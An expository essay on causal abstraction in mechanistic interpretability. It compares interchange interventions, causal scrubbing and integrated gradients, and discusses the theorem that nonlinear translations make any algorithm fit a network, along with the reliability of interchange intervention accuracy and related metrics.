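Comparing the methods' high-level models shows which questions each method leaves open. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour on similar inputs. It corresponds to a high-level model with only an input and an output. The fitted model may be a decision tree with many steps, but LIME doesn't compare those steps with anything inside the network, so two networks that behave alike get the same explanation even if they work differently.

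The framework also connects integrated gradients to interchange interventions, two methods that look unrelated. Integrated gradients scores each neuron in a layer by its average effect on the output as the activations move from a chosen baseline to their actual values. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline. Researchers usually use zeros as the baseline. If they use the source input's activations instead, subtracting the sum of the scores from the actual output gives exactly the result of an interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that this is slower than swapping the activations directly.

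Geiger's lecture slides, *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, present steering, causal mediation and causal abstraction as separate topics, with ablation, concept erasure and circuits under mediation. This separation suits the different claims researchers make with these methods, even if all the methods fit into one formalism.

Each method also keeps its own assumptions under a shared formalism. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, lists several for activation patching. Two of them are that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways and that patching does not activate a normally dormant parallel circuit. For causal abstraction, the assumption is that the correspondence between network and algorithm holds under intervention. Interchange interventions test this directly, but only for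 the swaps researchers run.

### Where causal scrubbing disagrees

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and co-authors proposed in 2022, is the closest alternative to the interchange intervention test. Both start from an algorithm and a hypothesis about where the algorithm's variables are in the network. In causal scrubbing, however, the researcher makes only replacements that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is right. In the addition network with base (1, 2, 3), S₁ is 3 and w is 3. The activations at L₁ may come from (3, 0, 9), whose first two numbers also add up to 3, and those at L₂ from (8, 8, 3). The output should still be 6. Parts of the network that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get activations from random inputs. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after these replacements.

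The researcher uses the algorithm only to select the replacement inputs and never intervenes on it. Geiger and colleagues therefore use the same on/off model for causal scrubbing as for circuit analysis. Either of the two tests can pass when the other fails.

Suppose someone claims that L₁ and L₂ each carry all three numbers, and that the network outputs the average of the two sums. This claim is false, but it passes scrubbing because the only input that agrees with (1, 2, 3) on all three numbers is (1, 2, 3) itself, so scrubbing replaces nothing. An interchange intervention refutes the claim. With L₁ taken from (4, 5, 6), the claim predicts an output of (15 + 6)/2 = 10.5, but the network gives 12.

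A network could check whether a number is between 5 and 10 by running five identical copies of the check and outputting the majority result. Under a false hypothesis, two copies check only "at least 5", two check only "at most 10", one checks both, and the output is yes if at least four of the five are satisfied. Replacing one copy's activations, or the matching variable in the hypothesis, never changes the output, so the false hypothesis passes every interchange intervention on a single variable.

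Scrubbing shows that this hypothesis is wrong. In one example, the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, and the base is 7. The hypothesis allows the first two copies to take their activations from 18, which is also at least 5, and the next two from 1, which is also at most 10. In the real network, each of these replacements changes the copy's yes to a no. With randomly chosen replacement inputs, at least three of the four copies change in 5 cases out of 16, and the network's answer becomes wrong. Later versions of the interchange test, which replace several variables at once, also reject this hypothesis.

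Causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately, which lets it combine more inputs than an ordinary run of the network can. This can expose errors that interchange interventions miss, but the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. Scrubbing also compares average performance, so a replacement that improves performance on some inputs can hide one that reduces it on others.

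Both tests check only the network's output. If that output is the same for every input, any algorithm that produces it passes, no matter how many invented steps the algorithm contains. The full definition of constructive abstraction is stricter because it also compares the intermediate variables.

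## Does a match show that the network runs the algorithm?

To show that an algorithm is an abstraction of a network, a researcher has to choose which activations count as which values. The same freedom arose when philosophers asked what makes a physical object a computer. An early answer, which Geiger and colleagues trace to Hilary Putnam (1967), was that an object runs a program if its physical states can be mapped to the program's states so that the two sequences correspond step by step. Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) later argued that almost anything passes this test. For example, we could label a wall clock's state at noon "the inputs are 1, 2 and 3", its state a minute later "the first two add up to 3", and its state a minute after that "the output is 6". Under these labels the clock has added three numbers, and we could choose other labels under which it has played a move in chess.

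The labels cover only one run, so they don't specify what the clock would have done with the inputs 4, 5 and 6. David Chalmers therefore also required that the program's state have several parts, that each part correspond to a separate part of the object, and that the causal relations among the parts match. Many philosophers presumed that requirements like these would exclude the clock.

### What implementation requires

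In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to define "match". Their first premise is that explaining behaviour by a computation is a form of causal explanation, in the interventionist sense. Some philosophers, such as Gualtiero Piccinini, reject this premise. If the premise is right, a computational model must contain variables that someone could intervene on. In a Turing machine, these variables are the tape cells at each moment, and an intervention sets a cell to a chosen symbol and prevents it from being rewritten.

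A system that implements the model must then have the same causal structure, possibly after a bijective translation. This leads to the paper's principle of "no computation without abstraction", which is that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system.

The name plays on Jerry Fodor's "no computation without representation", the view that a system computes only if its states represent something. Geiger and colleagues mostly reverse this dependence, so that what an internal state represents depends on its role in the algorithm. They take the meanings of inputs and outputs as given and set three conditions for an intermediate state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

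One variable in the algorithm for hierarchical equality meets all three conditions. It is True exactly when the second pair of shapes matches, and the algorithm's answer depends on it. If someone sets it to False when the shapes match, it misrepresents them and the answer is wrong. Any part of a network that corresponds to this variable inherits its content.

Allowing more kinds of translation therefore allows more claims about what a network represents. In the circuit described earlier, one component computes whether the first pair matches and another computes the final answer directly. To set "the second pair matches" to True, a researcher has to make the second component copy the first. In such cases Geiger and colleagues identify the representation with an operation on the circuit, because no component or set of its states can serve as the representation. Many people would say instead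 that this circuit doesn't use the two-verdict algorithm.

### A proof that every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is much worse than one odd circuit. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts and digital images can;
- at every layer, different inputs produce different activations;
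- at every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations makes the later layers produce it;
- the network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one to spare in every layer;
- the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network under some bijective translation, when interchange interventions are the only test. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random initial weights meet the second assumption with probability 1, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce nearly all their outputs in practice.

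The proof builds the translation in two steps. The first step chooses new coordinates for a layer so that each coordinate on its own has a different value for every activation vector that occurs. This is possible because the vectors that occur can be put in a list, while the real numbers cannot. Every coordinate then identifies the whole input, so a researcher can read any variable of any algorithm from any one of them.

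If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 7, 9), swapping one coordinate produces a hybrid, with one coordinate that identifies (4, 7, 9) and others that identify (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this hybrid, so the first step has not determined which activations it stands for. The second step assigns it unused activations that make the later layers output the algorithm's prediction. That output is 14 if the hypothesis is that the network adds x and y first, and 17 if the hypothesis is that it adds y and z first. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are always enough for all the hybrids because small changes to the activations don't change the output.

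The translation thus contains a complete table of the algorithm's predictions, and the network only has to supply activations that lead to each output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The proof does not establish whether anyone could learn such a translation from a limited number of examples.

### Alignments with untrained networks

To find out, they repeated the distributed alignment search (DAS) experiments with three kinds of translation: none, the usual linear one, and a reversible neural network (a RevNet) whose size they could vary. In a network with three 16-neuron layers trained on hierarchical equality, the RevNet gave close to perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in every layer. The linear translation gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the earlier ones, so a researcher who used only that translation might conclude that the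 network has finished using the two verdicts by the third layer.

They then tested networks with random weights, which cannot do the task and so fall outside the theorem. The largest RevNet still reached an IIA of over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%.

The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested the algorithm on four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With random weights, all four reached an IIA of 100%. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which don't learn the task even when fully trained.

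Training affected how complex the translation had to be. The largest Pythia model began to solve the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training, but RevNets with one or two layers did so only later in training. The linear translation came close only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

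Sutter and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the right algorithm. Let a, b and c each be true if a given pair of objects matches. The formulas "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. The researchers trained one network so that its second layer held the intermediate steps of the first formula. At that layer, a linear translation gave a nearly perfect IIA for the first formula and about 0.75 for the second. With the RevNet, the difference almost disappeared. The same happened when they trained a network on the second formula.

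One exception was an algorithm for hierarchical equality that only stores the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50% under all three translations. When trained on 1,000 examples, the RevNet reached an IIA above 99% on those examples, but it could not fit 1.28 million. The theorem guarantees that a suitable translation exists, but that translation was apparently too complicated for the RevNet to learn.

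### Restricting the translation

Geiger and colleagues partly accept the result. As long as the aim is to explain one fixed behaviour, they are inclined to count abstraction under any translation as sufficient for implementation. A researcher can learn from such an abstraction how to control the network one variable at a time, in terms of notions such as "same shape", which is what a good explanation provides on an interventionist view. They compare the theorem to results that people usually welcome, which show that any agent that performs well enough must contain some model of its environment.

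The untrained Pythia models are a problem for this reply. They cannot choose the right name on their own, and they do so after a swap only because the RevNet has learned how to make them. The swap does control the output, but this control depends on the model and the RevNet together, so it is little evidence of what the model does alone.

Their reply also addresses prediction. Suppose a child can do hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child really uses the two-verdict algorithm, the skill should carry over to arrows pointing up and down, provided the child can tell the two apart. An explanation that relies on variables foreign to the system gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues therefore agree that predicting new cases requires limits on which translations are allowed, and that the right limits may differ between brains and artificial networks.

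Most researchers allow only linear translations. This limit was enough to pick out the right formula in the experiment with known algorithms. Geiger and colleagues also report that Huang and co-authors, using only linear translations, could predict how language models would behave on unfamiliar variants of a task, such as judging whether a price in Turkish lira lay in a given range. But linearity is an assumption about networks, and the small recurrent networks with "onion" representations violate it. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such violation in a pretrained large language model. Linear translations can also perform part of the task themselves: Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that IIA with linear translations was higher than the model's own accuracy.

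A researcher could instead allow any translation but penalise complexity. The Pythia results suggest this would be informative, since simple translations succeed only once the model has learned the task. But nobody has a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy. Researchers who trained probes had the same argument a few years earlier, proposed several measures, and never settled on one.

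Testing on new inputs looks more promising, if they differ enough from the training inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but the names were not. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, even complex translations failed on the untrained model, while on the trained model the RevNet still scored 100% and the linear translation did reasonably well. But new inputs of the same kind are too weak a test. In the equality task, every test input was a fresh set of random numbers, and the RevNet still scored above 80% on untrained networks.

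The theory in the 2025 journal paper by Geiger and colleagues doesn't assume any particular kind of feature, so the choice of features is part of the hypothesis being tested. This is reasonable as long as the hypothesis can fail, as it can when a researcher commits in advance to a linear translation of eight dimensions. But if the researcher may pick any bijection after seeing the swaps, the hypothesis can't fail, because the theorem guarantees that some bijection fits.

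### Other ways a match can mislead

Even with simple translations, the answer may not be unique. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and co-authors showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit one network and that one algorithm can fit several subspaces of it. Some of this non-uniqueness is harmless. For example, an algorithm that records only whether the first pair matches is a simplified version of the two-verdict algorithm, so it will fit every network that the two-verdict algorithm fits.

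Algorithms that contradict each other are a bigger problem, but experiments can sometimes distinguish between them. In the logic task of Li and colleagues, "(A and B) or C" always gives the same answer as "(A or C) and (B or C)". The researchers started with a hypothesis that contained only the final answer. Examining the inputs on which it failed showed that the variable "A and B" was missing, and a second round showed that A was missing too. Both variables belong to the first formula.

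A post on the forum LessWrong, *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, raises a different worry, that a valid abstraction can identify the wrong cause. Its example is a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that copies the first input to an intermediate variable and from there to the output. The second input has no effect. If the two inputs are always equal, an algorithm that copies a single input to the output is a valid abstraction even when the alignment pairs its input with the network's second one. Every intervention on the intermediate variable has the predicted result, but on the input (1, 0) the algorithm predicts 0 and the network gives 1.

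Commenters replied that any explanation depends on assumptions about the inputs, and that this one should simply state its condition, "the two inputs are equal". The post's author answered that the condition would make the predictions correct, but the explanation still wouldn't describe the mechanism well, even on the two permitted inputs. The problem is easy to fix in this example because anyone can set the inputs separately. But in a set of prompts for a language model, many properties may vary together without the researcher noticing.

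In the third dispute, Makelov and co-authors argued that swapping a subspace, as DAS does, can change the output by activating a normally inactive pathway. For example, a network might output its input x using three neurons. Neuron a equals x but does not affect the output, neuron b is always 0, and neuron c equals x. The output is 2b + c. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, swapping the sum a + b while keeping the difference a − b fixed makes the sum 5 and leaves the difference at 1, so a becomes 3 and b becomes 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the network used the sum to produce its output, even though c, which normally determines the output, has not changed.

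Wu and co-authors replied that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. The example partly supports them, because the output can also be written as (a + b) − (a − b) + c. In these variables, the sum affects the output on every run and the difference cancels it, so whether the pathway is inactive depends on how the output is described. Geiger is an author of both the published critique and the reply.

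### How far to trust the score

Even a well-chosen translation leaves the question of what a given IIA means. In July 2026, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, pointed out that researchers usually report a single number from a few thousand swaps, often after checking the results along the way. A standard bound gives the number of swaps needed to get within a margin ε of the true score with probability 1 − δ:

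n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, a margin of five percentage points takes 738 swaps, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400. The bound holds only if the researcher fixes the number of swaps beforehand, so Asiaee also provides intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks the results, and a version that needs 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in the paper's experiments. The true score depends on how the swaps are chosen. The test is much milder if each variable has a 10% chance of being swapped than if it has a 50% chance, and the two scores support different claims.

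An average can also hide where an explanation fails. Li and colleagues therefore relax the 2021 search for cliques. Among the inputs the model answers correctly, they look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs pass the swaps in both directions, instead of requiring every pair to pass. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, which the 2021 method could not do.

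They applied this to Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, using prompts that listed ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Across all pairs, 24% passed. The well-explained group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the hypothesis failed for those in the middle. IIA was 90% on new inputs selected by a classifier that used only the position, and 98% on those selected by a classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder.

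Their other result calls for more caution. They looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language spoken in a city, separately from its country, continent and other attributes. The IIA was 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. As with the 2021 cliques, a subspace with no effect would also score well within such groups. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general. They also note that the method needs a starting hypothesis, and that they tested it mostly on hypotheses with a single variable.

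*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each of more than thirty metrics could tell valid high-level explanations of a system from broken ones. The tests used ten systems whose correct explanations are uncontroversial, including systems with discrete and continuous states, and both static systems and ones that change over time. The researchers also made broken versions of each by altering either the system or the explanation so that the two no longer matched. Metrics based on predicting outputs, on sensitivity to inputs or on the information in internal states did not reliably detect the difference. Causal metrics did, but only if they also included interventions on the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out.

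IIA compares only outputs, so it normally lacks that check. Méloux and colleagues propose a new metric, the causal abstraction error. It passed every test, and its value could stabilize after as few as 30 sampled interventions. Testing the omitted parts is a stricter standard than constructive abstraction. In the hand-built equality network, the second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm, yet changing it can change the answer. Méloux and colleagues wrote all ten alignments by hand, so their results don't show how well the metric would work with a translation as flexible as a RevNet.
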